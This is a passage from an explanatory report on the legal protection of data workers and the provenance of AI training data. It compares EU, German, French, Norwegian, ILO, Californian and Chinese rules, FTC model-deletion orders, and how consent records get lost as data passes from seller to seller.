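A client that buys ratings would start by mapping its suppliers. Using only information it can reasonably get, it would identify where serious harm is most likely, then examine those areas in depth. Its risk factors must include how well the supplier's country enforces its laws. A client that sent work abroad because nobody enforces the rules there would have to treat the lack of enforcement as a warning sign.

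If the client cannot deal with every problem at once, it must start with the most severe and most likely ones. For example, it could address trauma among people who read descriptions of child abuse before it addresses late payments, and a regulator could not fine it merely for leaving the late payments until later.

To meet its duty of prevention, the client usually asks the vendor to promise in a contract to follow the client's code of conduct, and then has to check that the vendor does. Where relevant, the client must also change its own purchasing practices and help a small supplier that could not otherwise afford to comply. A client whose price is too low for the vendor to pay a decent wage might therefore have to pay more.

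If other measures fail, the client must stop giving the vendor new business and, where the contract allows, suspend existing work. It need not suspend work if doing so would clearly cause more harm than continuing. These rules cover only suspensions over harm, so they would not stop a client from dropping a vendor because of bad publicity, as Meta may have done with Sama.

The duty to remedy is narrower. A client must remedy harm that it caused or helped to cause, for example by paying compensation. If only the vendor caused the harm, the client may remedy it voluntarily. A dispute over unpaid hours could therefore depend on whether the client's price or deadline contributed to them.

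The client must also publish an annual statement and hear complaints from affected people and from unions that represent workers anywhere in the supply chain. If a complaint is well founded, the client can no longer claim ignorance and must act. The complaints procedure could help the African Content Moderators Union, which already collects evidence from vendors' files.

### Four laws compared

Older summaries of the EU directive are out of date because *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026), part of a simplification package, raised its threshold for European companies from 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover to 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion. It also lowered the ceiling on fines, which GIZ still gives as 5% of turnover. The table compares the EU directive with three national laws that were already in force.

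| Law | Companies covered | Suppliers covered | Penalty | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU directive, from July 2029 | EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in worldwide turnover; foreign companies with more than €1.5 billion in EU turnover | Direct and indirect | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover | Depends on national law |
| Germany's Supply Chain Act, 2023 | At least 1,000 employees in Germany | Direct; indirect only when there are solid signs of a violation | Fines of up to €8 million, or 2% of turnover for large companies | No new right to damages; unions and charities can bring workers' existing claims |
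| France's duty of vigilance, 2017 | French companies with at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide, counting subsidiaries | Those with an established business relationship | Court orders, with payments that mount until the company complies | Anyone with a legal interest, for orders or damages |
| Norway's Transparency Act, 2022 | Two of: 70 million kroner in revenue, 35 million in assets, 50 staff; includes foreign sellers taxed in Norway | The whole chain | Orders and fines | No right to damages; anyone can demand information |

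All four laws cover services, and France has already applied its law to them. In 2023 a Paris court ordered La Poste, the postal company, to improve its checks on subcontractors after a union sued over undocumented workers who sorted and delivered parcels. An appeal court upheld the ruling in 2025. The order concerned the quality of La Poste's plan and did not award the workers compensation.

Germany has been moving to loosen its supply chain law. A bill its cabinet approved in September 2025 would drop the duty to publish reports and limit fines to serious violations. The amended EU directive also lets countries narrow their older laws to match it, so Germany could raise its threshold from 1,000 employees to 5,000.

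### One order for ratings

Suppose an American developer sells AI services worth €2 billion a year in the EU. It has 400 employees in Germany and 300 in France, and pays tax in Norway. It buys ratings from an American platform whose contractors work in Kenya and the Philippines.

The EU directive would cover the developer once its EU sales had passed the threshold in two consecutive years. The platform is a direct business partner of the developer, which uses the ratings to develop its service. The duty still applies if the workers are contractors, because the rights the directive protects include a "living income" for self-employed workers.

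Supply chain laws may not help a worker recover unpaid earnings. If the platform closes a Kenyan contractor's account just before payday, the platform may be the only company that caused the harm, in which case the developer does not have to compensate her. She can complain to the developer or to a European regulator. The regulator could fine the developer for careless checks, but she would not receive the money.

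She could try suing the developer in Europe. The original directive gave people harmed by a breach an EU-wide right to claim damages, and made that right apply even when foreign law would normally govern the case. The 2026 amendment removed both provisions. Under the EU's general rules, the law of the country where the damage occurred usually applies. A European court would therefore probably judge her claim under Kenyan law, so her rights would again depend largely on where the client sent the work. She would also have to persuade that court to hear a case against an American company.

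With EU sales of €1.4 billion, the developer would have no obligations under the directive. The platform would probably not be covered either way, because it sells to American developers and has little EU turnover, even though Europeans use the models its workers helped to train. Surge AI's worldwide revenue in 2024 was below the threshold. A platform based in the EU could also fall outside the directive because it has too few employees, since contractors count only if they meet the EU Court of Justice's test for being workers.

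Germany's act would not cover a developer with 400 German employees, but it might reach the platform through one of the developer's customers. If a German carmaker builds the developer's model into its cars, the developer is its direct supplier and the platform is an indirect one. The carmaker's duty would cover the developer from the start, but it would have to investigate the platform only after solid signs of abuse, such as a newspaper report.

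France's law would not cover the developer either, but it does apply to Teleperformance, whose subsidiaries employ people in the Philippines and many other countries. In 2019 the French legal charity Sherpa and UNI Global Union, an international union federation, formally demanded that Teleperformance improve its vigilance plan. In December 2022 the company signed a global agreement with UNI on the right to organise. The law may have helped, but so may the Colombian government's investigation of the company, announced weeks earlier, and a sharp fall in the company's share price.

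Under Norway's act, the rater could herself ask the developer in writing how it deals with risks on the platform. The developer would normally have three weeks to answer. Its reply might give her useful evidence, but GIZ points out that the act does not require companies to reveal details such as pay per task or rejection rates.

### Rules built for factories

Much data work has no site where an inspector could count the fire exits or compare the payroll with the time clock, as they could in a garment factory. GIZ argues that compliance systems depend on visible workplaces and physical goods, while data workers do their tasks remotely under automated management. The problem is smaller at outsourcing firms, whose offices an inspector can visit.

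Even pay is hard to check on a platform. Suppose a worker gets ten cents for each accepted task. In one day she spends six hours completing 240 tasks and another two looking for work, and the client rejects a fifth of her submissions. She earns $19.20 for eight hours, or $2.40 an hour. Someone who knew only the price per task and her working speed would calculate $4 an hour. The platform records the rejections and the time spent looking for work in its logs, but the laws do not require it to publish them.

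Under the EU directive, a client can ask for the platform's rejection logs. If the supplier has fewer than 5,000 employees, the client may ask only when it cannot reasonably get the information elsewhere, but these records usually exist only in the platform's systems. The supplier can try to protect them as trade secrets, unless they are essential for identifying harm. The client can therefore find out what its raters earn, but it has less reason to do so because its first survey relies on information that is already reasonably available. As a result, abuse that nobody has documented may never be examined closely.

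GIZ's claim that existing and proposed laws ignore the self-employed is too strong, given what the EU directive says about living income. But the laws are still harder to apply to self-employed workers, because a client cannot simply check their pay against the minimum wage. The client would have to work out for itself what counts as a living income for someone who may work ten hours a week on one platform and thirty on another.

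Complaints could fill some of the gaps in what clients know, but few organisers and local policymakers at GIZ's consultations in Africa and Asia knew much about the EU directive. A complaints procedure does little to help workers who have never heard of it, especially if they do not know which client to complain to.

### The objections of business

The companies that lobbied for the amendment objected mainly to cost. The European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)* describes the change as a way to make the EU more competitive and to protect smaller businesses from large companies' requests for information. The United States also objected to European rules for American companies, and in August 2025 the EU promised to try to keep the directive from unduly restricting transatlantic trade.

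The worry about small suppliers is reasonable in data work. The firm in Andhra Pradesh that supplies about a dozen data companies could receive a separate code of conduct and questionnaire from each. Clients could avoid much of this duplication by sharing one audit, which the directive allows. The directive also requires them to pay for any outside audit of a small supplier.

Companies also argue that wider duties will drive them out of poor countries, because leaving Kenya is easier than proving that conditions there are good. Meta's move from Nairobi to Accra makes this plausible. But a client has less reason to move if its duties apply in every country than if it faces a lawsuit in one. Better treatment may also cost little, as OpenAI's contract with Sama suggests.

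The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a non-profit that tracks companies' conduct, called the original directive a milestone for affected groups. The amendment leaves the due diligence steps mostly intact but applies them to far fewer companies. A company with €500 million in EU sales can buy as many ratings as one with €2 billion. The European Commission must consider by July 2031 whether to lower the thresholds again and whether high-risk sectors need special rules.

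### The forced labour ban covers products

From December 2027 the EU will ban the sale of products made with forced labour, whatever the size of the seller. The regulation defines a product as an item that people can value in money and trade. It does not cover services, so it excludes ratings and labels bought from abroad and chatbots that people use online. Even if a court accepted Daniel Motaung's allegation of human trafficking, the ban could not keep Facebook off the European market.

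A robot is a product, and the ban covers forced labour at any stage of production, but nobody has yet tested whether production includes filming people to train the robot. Forced labour means work that someone has not volunteered to do and does under threat of a penalty, so the pressure on the Delhi tailors to keep their cameras on would probably not qualify.

### The EU's Platform Work Directive

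The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 protects people who work through platforms inside the EU, wherever the platform is based. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. If the facts suggest that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes that person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise.

Some of its rules also protect the genuinely self-employed. A platform may not use automated systems to process data about their emotional state or private conversations, and only a human may decide to close an account. The freelancers who complained about Outlier could benefit from these rules as well as from the GDPR.

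The directive does not protect a contractor in Nairobi, even if she does the same tasks for a platform based in Paris, because she does not work in the EU. It therefore widens the legal gap between hiring in Vienna and hiring in Nairobi. This gives platforms that want to avoid the new rules one more reason to send tasks to Nairobi, unless the tasks require someone who lives in Europe.

### The ILO's convention on platform work

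The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency in which governments, employers and unions agree labour standards, has tried to close this kind of gap. On 12 June 2026 it adopted Convention No. 193, the first global treaty with binding standards for gig work, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions.

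The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) covers employees and contractors, online and in person. RIPESS (2026), a network that promotes cooperatives and other social enterprises, gives data labelling as an example of the online work covered. Under the convention, platforms would have to explain in writing, on request, any automated decision that seriously affects someone's access to work. They would also have to review, with appropriate human involvement, automated decisions to withhold pay or close an account. The Kenyans who said that Remotasks closed their accounts before payday lacked this kind of protection.

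Workers could also refuse tasks that they reasonably believe put their life or health in serious and imminent danger. The convention is weaker on pay. It guarantees the minimum wage only to employees, and only calls on governments to consider extending it to contractors.

Under Article 19 of Convention No. 193, the terms of a worker in cross-border work should "preferably" follow the law of the country where she does the work, unless national law or an international agreement provides otherwise, "taking into account the contractual arrangements". De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, reads this together with Article 21, which promises workers easy access to remedies. On his reading, a clause that sends a worker to a distant court cannot be upheld if it makes a small claim impractical to pursue.

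De Stefano assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, and his reading is generous. "Preferably" is a weak word in a treaty, and a platform will argue that the phrase about contracts protects its choice of Californian law. The employers' side also saw flexibility in the text. The Nation Thailand reports that the head of the International Organisation of Employers welcomed each country's freedom to decide who counts as an employee. A country could still write De Stefano's reading into its own law, because ILO conventions set only a minimum.

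Article 24 may matter more because it requires each country that ratifies the convention to apply it to people who work in its territory, and to the platforms and intermediaries that operate there. If Kenya ratified, it would have to protect contractors working there whatever the United States did. It could still struggle to enforce a decision against a platform with no office or money in Kenya.

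The convention also places no duties on the client. It governs platforms, and requires governments to divide responsibility between the platforms and any intermediaries. A firm like Sama, with salaried staff in an office, may not count as a platform, because the definition requires automated systems that organise or facilitate work. Governments can exclude limited categories of platform or worker if applying the rules would cause special problems.

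Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No. 193* (2026) notes that the convention binds only countries that ratify it, and none appears to have done so yet. It will take effect a year after two countries ratify it, so December 2027 at the earliest. Unions in Mauritius met the labour minister in September to press for ratification, according to BWI's *Mauritius*. *Labor group urges PHL ratification of ILO convention* (Ecaldre, 2026) reports a similar call in the Philippines.

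The governments with the most influence over data work did not vote for the convention. The United States voted against it and India abstained, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. In *ILO Adopts Convention Governing Platform Workers*, Littler, another American law firm, thinks ratification is unlikely in the United States but more likely in many European countries. If only European countries ratify the convention, it will apply where workers already have the most protection and where it adds the least.

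### Voluntary schemes

Clients can also adopt standards without a law. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include several large AI developers, published guidance on buying data work in 2021. The partnership asks clients to pay above the local living wage, pilot the tasks, write clear instructions and give workers a way to reach them. Clients are the right party to address because they decide the price and the instructions. Google DeepMind worked with the partnership on a 2022 case study of how the company had adopted the guidelines. The study is the company's own account of its procedures, and outsiders have not checked what its data workers earn.

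Much of the European legislation draws on the OECD's due diligence guidance, which asks companies to follow similar steps voluntarily. About 50 governments run contact points that hear complaints under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. The contact points can mediate, but a company may refuse to take part.

Fairwork's scores come from an outsider, which is an advantage. Fairwork's researchers have obtained improvements from some companies, but they need access, which Sama refused. Certificates can also hide poor treatment of workers. Sama advertised itself as a B Corp, a label for companies with high social and environmental standards. GIZ explains that a company needed 80 of 200 points overall to qualify, so a good environmental score could make up for a bad one on workers. B Lab, which awards the label, announced minimum requirements in each area from 2026.

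The garment industry relied on private audits like these for years, sometimes with terrible results. In September 2012, a fire killed more than 250 people at a Karachi factory that had received a respected certificate for its working conditions only weeks earlier.

### The Bangladesh accord

The Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in April 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Within weeks, clothing brands began signing the Accord on Fire and Building Safety with two global union federations. More than 200 brands eventually joined.

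Under the accord, independent engineers inspected the brands' suppliers and published what they found. The brands had to make sure factories could afford the repairs, and to stop buying from factories that refused to make them. If a brand broke its promises, the unions could take it to binding arbitration. They did so twice, and both brands settled, one for $2.3 million.

By the time a Bangladeshi body took over the inspections in 2020, the accord had covered more than 1,600 factories and some two million workers. The accord reported that the factories had fixed over 90% of the hazards found in the first inspections, and the inspection reports behind that figure were public. Other things also changed during this period, including Bangladesh's minimum wage, so not every improvement in the industry was due to the accord.

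An experiment with a separate safety programme, set up by North American brands, gives better evidence that pressure from buyers can work. The economist Laura Boudreau studied 84 factories, and buyers enforced a Bangladeshi law on workplace safety committees at a randomly chosen group of them. In results published in 2024, those factories complied more and did better on safety measures, and she found no sign of harm to wages or employment. This is encouraging for data work because it suggests that foreign clients can make up for weak local enforcement without destroying jobs.

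GIZ notes that AI supply chains have no equivalent to the accord's public supplier lists, independent checks and enforceable promises. A similar accord for data work could give inspectors access to task logs as well as offices, and let unions take a client to arbitration over prices too low for suppliers to pay a living wage.

Copying the accord country by country would work badly, however, because labelling contracts are easy to move. Bangladesh was the world's second-largest clothing exporter, and brands could not easily replace thousands of factories there. An accord for data work would have to bind each client wherever it buys. Several large developers would probably need to sign together, because one that signed alone would pay more than its rivals. The clothing brands signed together only after a disaster that made front pages worldwide, and the harm from data work is much less visible.

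## What must developers disclose about where data came from, and what if it was collected unlawfully?

The EU and California require developers to publish summaries of their training data, so a photographer may be able to read a summary of what went into a model even though she has almost no chance of finding out where it was trained. China requires developers to explain their training data to inspectors. These duties depend on where a company offers its model, so it cannot avoid them by gathering the data elsewhere. But none of them requires developers to tell the public in which country people produced the data, what they agreed to or how they were paid.

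### The EU's public summary

Under the EU's AI Act, anyone who has put a new general-purpose model on the EU market since August 2025 must publish a summary of its training data. This includes models that people can download for free. The summary has to follow a template, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) gives the reasons behind it. It covers every stage of training and has these parts:

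- **General information:** the provider, the model, the date it went on the EU market, the languages in the data and its rough size. Where the information is readily available and relevant, the provider also describes regional or demographic features of the data.
- **Public datasets:** the name of each large one and a link to it.
- **Private datasets:** for works licensed from rights holders, only whether there is a deal and whether it covers text, images, audio or video. The provider names datasets from other third parties, such as data brokers, only if they are already publicly known.
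- **Scraped data:** the crawler's name and behaviour, the dates, the kinds of website, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content. Small companies can list fewer.
- **User data:** which of the provider's products it came from.
- **Synthetic data:** which AI models generated it.
- **Other sources:** a free description. The examples include datasets that people labelled on commission and human-generated data for reinforcement learning, the training stage that uses human feedback.
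- **Processing:** how the provider respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content.

Human feedback therefore counts, as do labels a developer orders from a firm like Sama. The template does not mention recordings made to order. A developer that buys a finished set of voice recordings would probably report it as a private dataset, and one that commissions new recordings could report them in the box for other sources. A general description is enough in either case. The template has no field for the country where people worked, the consent they gave or their working conditions.

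The Commission requires little detail about licensed works because the rights holders are parties to the agreements and already know about them. That reasoning does not apply to data workers, whose contracts are with a vendor or platform that may never tell them who the client is. The summary is one of the few places where they could have found out.

Many robot models may not need a summary. Commission guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training used a large amount of computing power and it can generate language, images or video. A model that only controls a robot's arms may fall outside that definition, even if it learned from film of Shoba Kirubakaran's hands. But *GPAI Training Transparency*, where the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin tracks the summaries, lists several of Google's Gemini Robotics models as missing one.

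### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-5.2

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is seven pages long and dated 30 July 2026, three days before the Commission could start enforcing the duty to publish these summaries. The template's rules require publication by the day a model goes on the EU market, which for GPT-5.2 was 11 December 2025.

A photographer would learn from OpenAI's disclosure that the company trained on more than a billion images and on text from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and that its own crawled data dates from about 2018 to August 2025. OpenAI designed its crawler, GPTBot, to obey robots.txt, so she can ask whoever runs her website to block it. But OpenAI announced the name only in August 2023, so nobody could have blocked the crawler by name during about the first five years of that period.

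She could not find out whether OpenAI had crawled her site. The template requires domain names, but OpenAI lists only types of site, such as patent repositories and "region-specific portals". It names no private datasets. The template has yes and no boxes for whether the provider has licensing deals. OpenAI added a third box, "Other", and noted that its partnerships cover more than access to content.

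A data worker would learn even less. In the summary's two-sentence entry on other sources, OpenAI states that it "and our vendors" create data and that experienced professionals helped to produce examples of office work. It names no vendor or country. A woman who ranked chatbot answers in Nairobi could not tell whether she had helped to train GPT-5.2, and a Dutch freelancer who wanted to send OpenAI a data access request would be guessing whether the company held her data. The freelancer would at least know where to send the request, because the summary lists the provider as an Irish company in Dublin.

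OpenAI broke no rule by leaving out the vendors, since the template does not require their names. Its omission of domain names is harder to defend, but AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported in August that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. AIAL had to hunt for many of the documents, and found OpenAI's on a general help page instead of with the model's documentation.

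By early December the lab had found 80 summaries and judged that 46 models still lacked one. It gave GPT-5.2 a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and gave Anthropic's and Meta's models similar grades. Pleias, a small French developer, got an A+ for both. The lab devised the grades itself and wants fuller disclosure. Pleias has an easier task because it trains on openly licensed and public domain material, but its summary shows that a provider can fill in the template properly. AIAL adds that, according to the news site Euractiv, the Commission's AI Office is investigating compliance. The maximum fine for non-compliance is the same as for breaching the copyright policy duty.

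### Data rules for high-risk systems

The AI Act has stricter rules for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Article 10 requires providers of these systems to manage how they collect, label and clean their data, and to consider where it came from and, for personal data, why it was originally collected. Providers record this in technical documentation, which regulators can demand but the public cannot see.

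This requirement comes closer to addressing consent than anything in the public summary. If a company trained a hiring tool on videos that people had made for robot training, its records would have to show the change of purpose. The "origin" of data could mean the country it came from, but a provider might reasonably name a vendor instead. Article 10 covers labelling because mistakes in labels lead to mistakes in the system, so a provider must be able to explain the instructions its labellers followed but does not have to disclose what they earned.

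The duty was due to start in August 2026. An amendment that year postponed it to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

### California's law and xAI's challenge

California's *Civil Code section 3111*, added by the 2024 bill AB 2013, has applied since 1 January 2026. It requires developers to post documentation on the training data of any generative AI system they released in 2022 or later and made available to Californians, paid or free. The documentation must cover twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, whether they contain personal information, the types of label and the dates of collection.

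A developer could name a data vendor as a source, but the law requires only a high-level summary. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's entry describes its sources in broad groups, including information from users and human trainers. None of the twelve topics covers the country of collection, consent or working conditions. The law also has no penalty of its own, so the state would probably have to sue under its general unfair competition law.

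Elon Musk's xAI sued California's attorney general three days before the state's training data law took effect. In its complaint, xAI calls the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company argues that the law is vague, forces it to speak against its will and takes its trade secrets without compensation. It says that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. California replies that the required summaries are ordinary factual information about a product, and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal.

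A federal judge refused to block the law in March, and xAI appealed. Popular AI reports that the appeal court heard the case on 18 November and had not ruled ten days later, so the duty still applies. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends.

The answer would affect any American law requiring developers to disclose how they treat data workers. The rules on minerals that fund armed groups in the Democratic Republic of Congo provide a precedent. In 2015 a federal appeals court in Washington struck down a requirement that companies describe certain products as not "found to be DRC conflict free", because it forced them to pass judgement on themselves. Companies still had to report on the origin of their minerals. By the same logic, a rule requiring developers to name the countries where their labellers work would have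 a better chance in court than one requiring them to call their own labour practices unfair.

### China's rules on sources and labelling

China imposes the most direct duties on how developers obtain data. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in China, including those that foreign companies provide from abroad. Developers must use data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and get consent to use personal information unless another legal ground applies. They must also write clear labelling rules, train their labellers and check samples of the labelling. During an inspection, they must explain the source, size and type of their training data and how they labelled it.

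China's cybersecurity standards committee added detail in February 2024 in a document that the government later turned into a national standard. Under these rules, developers should keep contracts for data they buy and records of data they collect, combine any foreign data with domestic data, and give labellers enough time for each task. The rule on labelling time is the only one compared here that deals directly with conditions of data work, though it is meant to make labels accurate and does not mention pay.

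The Chinese rules are not only meant to protect the people in the data. They also say a developer should reject a source if more than 5% of a sample is illegal or harmful, which includes political content the government bans. The records are not public, and the measures do not specify which country's law determines whether data from abroad has a "lawful" source. A Chinese developer that bought recordings from Nairobi could show an inspector a valid contract with the vendor without showing that the speakers had consented.

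### What the European Data Protection Board wants scrapers to publish

Under the GDPR, a company that scrapes personal data normally has to tell the people concerned. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) allow for cases where contacting people would take disproportionate effort. For example, an AI developer that collects 20 years of forum posts without names cannot write to every author. But if it collects posts from a closed group of 5,000 people, along with their names and email addresses, it must contact them.

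A developer that cannot contact people individually still has to publish the categories of data, its purposes and legal basis, its sources and how its crawler behaves. If it cannot list every source, it should list as many as possible, describe the types it left out and explain why. The Board also recommends a searchable list of domain names and web addresses, with dates. A developer that reuses somebody else's scraped dataset should give the scraper's contact details and the conditions under which the scraper collected the data.

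OpenAI's list of site categories would fall well short of this. The guidelines add that the absence of a robots.txt file does not mean the people who appear on a website have agreed to anything. The Board expects most developers to rely on legitimate interest, but gives an example where this basis fails, in which a company collects public voice recordings to build a voice generator and takes no measures against misuse.

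The guidelines are not final. The Board adopted them on 7 July 2026 for a consultation that closed on 30 October, and the law firm Reed Smith does not expect the final version before the end of the year. They cover only scraping, so they would not help people who make recordings for a vendor. They also leave out brokers that scrape data to sell but do not train AI themselves. Sidley's *What Do the European Data Protection Board’s Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* explains that a scraper and a developer that buys its finished dataset are usually each responsible only for their own use. The law firm suggests that buyers look into a dataset's history.

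The table compares what each set of rules would reveal about the people behind the data.

| Rules | Who sees the information | Country of collection | Consent | Labour conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU public summary | Everyone | No; regional features of the data if readily available | No; only licensing deals and copyright opt-outs | No |
| EU high-risk rules, from December 2027 | Regulators | Origin of the data, which need not mean the country | Original purpose of collection, for personal data | No; only labelling methods |
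| California's AB 2013 | Everyone | No; sources or owners | No; only whether there is personal information | No; only types of label |
| China's measures and standard | Regulators | Source; the standard separates foreign from domestic data | Developers must have consent or another legal ground | Training and enough time per task; nothing on pay |
| EDPB's draft scraping guidelines | Everyone | No; a list of websites | Legal basis, and how the scraper collected a reused dataset | No |

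Regulators can learn more than the public about any model sold in Europe. The AI Act lets the AI Office ask a general-purpose provider where its data came from and how the provider obtained it. But the office has to keep trade secrets confidential, so a labeller in Nairobi would not see the answers.

### Does unlawful collection taint the finished model?

Disclosure matters most when the violations it reveals have consequences. In 2024, Ireland's regulator asked the European Data Protection Board whether a model remains lawful to use if its developer broke the GDPR in training it. The Board answered with three scenarios in Opinion 28/2024. To illustrate them, suppose a developer scrapes posts from a health forum without any lawful basis and trains a chatbot on them.

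In the first scenario, the chatbot still contains personal data from the posts and the developer runs it. Regulators then have to decide case by case whether training and running the chatbot serve separate purposes, and how much the original violation affects the later use. If the developer relies on legitimate interest to run the chatbot, the original violation counts against the developer.

In the second, the chatbot still contains personal data, but another company, say a German insurer, uses it. The insurer must make its own reasonable checks, including on where the data came from and whether a court or regulator has found a violation. The riskier the use, the more thorough the checks should be. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the Board warned that companies can face enforcement if they use other companies' models without assessing them.

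The last scenario is the most favourable to developers. If the developer anonymises the model before anyone uses it, the GDPR no longer applies to the model and the unlawful collection does not affect its later use. For the model to count as anonymous, the chance of extracting personal data from it, whether through a deliberate attack or an ordinary question, must be insignificant.

One can object that this lets a company break the law, remove the evidence and keep the benefit. The Board would answer that the GDPR protects personal data, and a model that contains none no longer threatens anyone's privacy. Regulators can still act on the original violation. The opinion lists fines and orders to delete the dataset or, in serious cases, the model itself, as long as the measure is proportionate. Deleting the model may be the only effective remedy because, as the 2026 guidelines acknowledge, a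 developer cannot easily delete personal data from a model after training.

### American orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has required several companies to delete models. The first such order to deal with AI training on users' photos concerned Everalbum, the Californian company behind the photo-storage app Ever. From 2017 it used customers' pictures to develop face recognition, which it sold to businesses. Everalbum told users that it would not apply face recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on, but the feature was on by default. Until April 2019, only users in the EU and in Illinois, Texas and Washington, three states with biometric data laws, had a choice.

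Under the 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos, as well as the photos of people who had closed their accounts. It paid no fine. By then the company had shut the app and renamed itself Paravision, and it said its newest face recognition model used none of the photos.

The other case concerned Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera company, and resembles the Meta glasses affair. The FTC alleged in 2023 that Ring had once given every employee, and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine, access to all customers' videos, and had used videos to train algorithms without consent. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million and to delete any models and algorithms derived from videos that its staff had unlawfully reviewed. The order protected customers but did not address the contractors in Ukraine, who got nothing from it.

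Both companies settled, and no court appears to have decided whether the FTC could force deletion on a company that contested the case. The agency also needs a legal violation, usually a broken promise or a practice that harms consumers in a way they cannot reasonably avoid, so a company that promised nothing is harder to pursue. The FTC relies largely on the company's sworn statement that it has deleted the models, because outsiders have few technical ways to check.

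Since 2006 the FTC's powers have expressly covered unfair or deceptive conduct that harms people abroad, if important parts of it happen in the United States. The FTC might therefore be able to act against an American start-up whose California office misled workers in India. There is no public sign that it has used this power to protect data workers.

### Why a buyer abroad may escape

If Everalbum had sold a copy of its face recognition model to an independent security firm in Singapore before the settlement, the firm could have kept it. The FTC's order bound only Everalbum, its staff, and others who acted with it and knew of the order. If the firm used the model only in Singapore, European law would not have applied either, even if some of the training photos showed Europeans. The Board's second scenario covers only companies that are themselves subject to the GDPR. A model that anyone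 can download is even harder to recall, because there may be thousands of copies in dozens of countries.

Regulators can sometimes reach a foreign company that does business with a local one. In January 2025 South Korea's privacy regulator ordered the Chinese-owned payment company Alipay to destroy a customer-scoring model built with data about users of Kakao Pay, a Korean payment app. Kakao Pay had sent the data abroad without the users' consent. Alipay had a commercial reason to cooperate because it was a partner and major shareholder of Kakao Pay, whereas the Singapore firm would have no such tie to the United States.

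A buyer may also escape because nobody broke a data protection law. Indian law probably did not require Egolab to get the Delhi tailors' consent when it filmed them in early 2026. If the GDPR did not apply to the filming, Egolab did not breach it either. A German carmaker could buy a robot trained on that footage, make every check that the Board recommends and find no violation.

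## Can a record of consent stay with the data across borders?

A carmaker that buys a robot trained on film of garment workers can find out whether the workers consented only if somebody recorded their consent and every company that held the film passed the record on. Keeping the record is technically easy, because it is a few lines of text beside a video file, but most companies along the way have little reason to do it. Nobody appears to have measured how often consent records stay with the data. Researchers who measured this for copyright licences found that conditions on the use of data nearly always disappear before the data reaches a finished product.

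### One clip, five hand-offs

Suppose a woman in Andhra Pradesh films herself making dosas so that the footage can be used to train robots. She sends the clip to a local subcontractor, which delivers it to a vendor. The vendor sells it to an aggregator, a company that combines footage from many vendors. The aggregator sells it to a client in California, whose engineers add it to a training set.

A provenance record is information that travels with data about who made it, where, on what terms and for what uses. For this clip, a useful one would contain:

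- the date and country of filming
- the notice she received, in the language she received it in
- the uses she agreed to, whether they include resale, and when her permission ends
- whether anyone else appears in the clip, and whether they agreed
- a code that stands for her, and an address where she can withdraw her consent

The code replaces her name because sending her name to every buyer would create a privacy problem. But somebody has to keep the list that matches codes to people. If the vendor keeps it, the list may be lost when the vendor closes, as Sama is doing.

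The record can get lost at every hand-off:

- **Woman to subcontractor:** There may be no record to lose. The market traders who filmed for Instawork in Bengaluru received nothing in writing.
- **Subcontractor to vendor:** The subcontractor delivers 500 clips and signs a clause promising that everyone in them consented. The vendor now has one promise in place of 500 records.
- **Vendor to aggregator:** Each vendor uses a different form, and the aggregator's database has a single field for terms of use. Staff fill it with whatever covers most of the clips.
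- **Aggregator to client:** Converting or cropping a video often deletes information stored inside the file. The aggregator may also hide its suppliers' names so that the client cannot buy from them directly.
- **Client to training set:** Software cuts the clip into short segments and mixes them with millions of others. Unless engineers copy the code onto each segment, nobody can find hers again.

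If each of five hand-offs preserves 90% of the consent records it receives, about 59% of clips arrive with one. For 95% to arrive with a record, each hand-off has to preserve about 99%. If four hand-offs preserve 99% and one careless company preserves only half, the share falls to about 48%. Real losses would probably come in batches, because a company that discards one record is likely to discard them all. A careful client could then drop any supplier that sends none.

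If the woman withdraws her consent, her request has to pass back through the same companies, and the client then has to match it to a surviving record. If each step succeeds nine times in ten, the request reaches the client and is matched for only about 35% of clips. A registry that clients could check directly would avoid sending requests back through the companies. India's consent managers could develop into such a registry, but the Indian act may not oblige a Californian client to check it.

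### What audits of licences have found

Licences resemble consent records in that both attach conditions to data, which each later holder is supposed to pass on. But a licence's conditions usually come from whoever made the dataset, who may not be the person the data describes.

The Data Provenance Initiative, a collective of volunteer researchers, published two large audits before 2025 that still show how records get lost. In *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023), legal and machine learning experts traced 1,858 text datasets back to their creators' own papers and web pages, then compared the licences they found with those on the sites where developers download data. GitHub showed no licence for 72% of the datasets, Papers with Code (since closed) for 70% and Hugging Face for 69%. After the tracing, only 30% still had none, so most of the missing licences existed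 but had been lost along the way.

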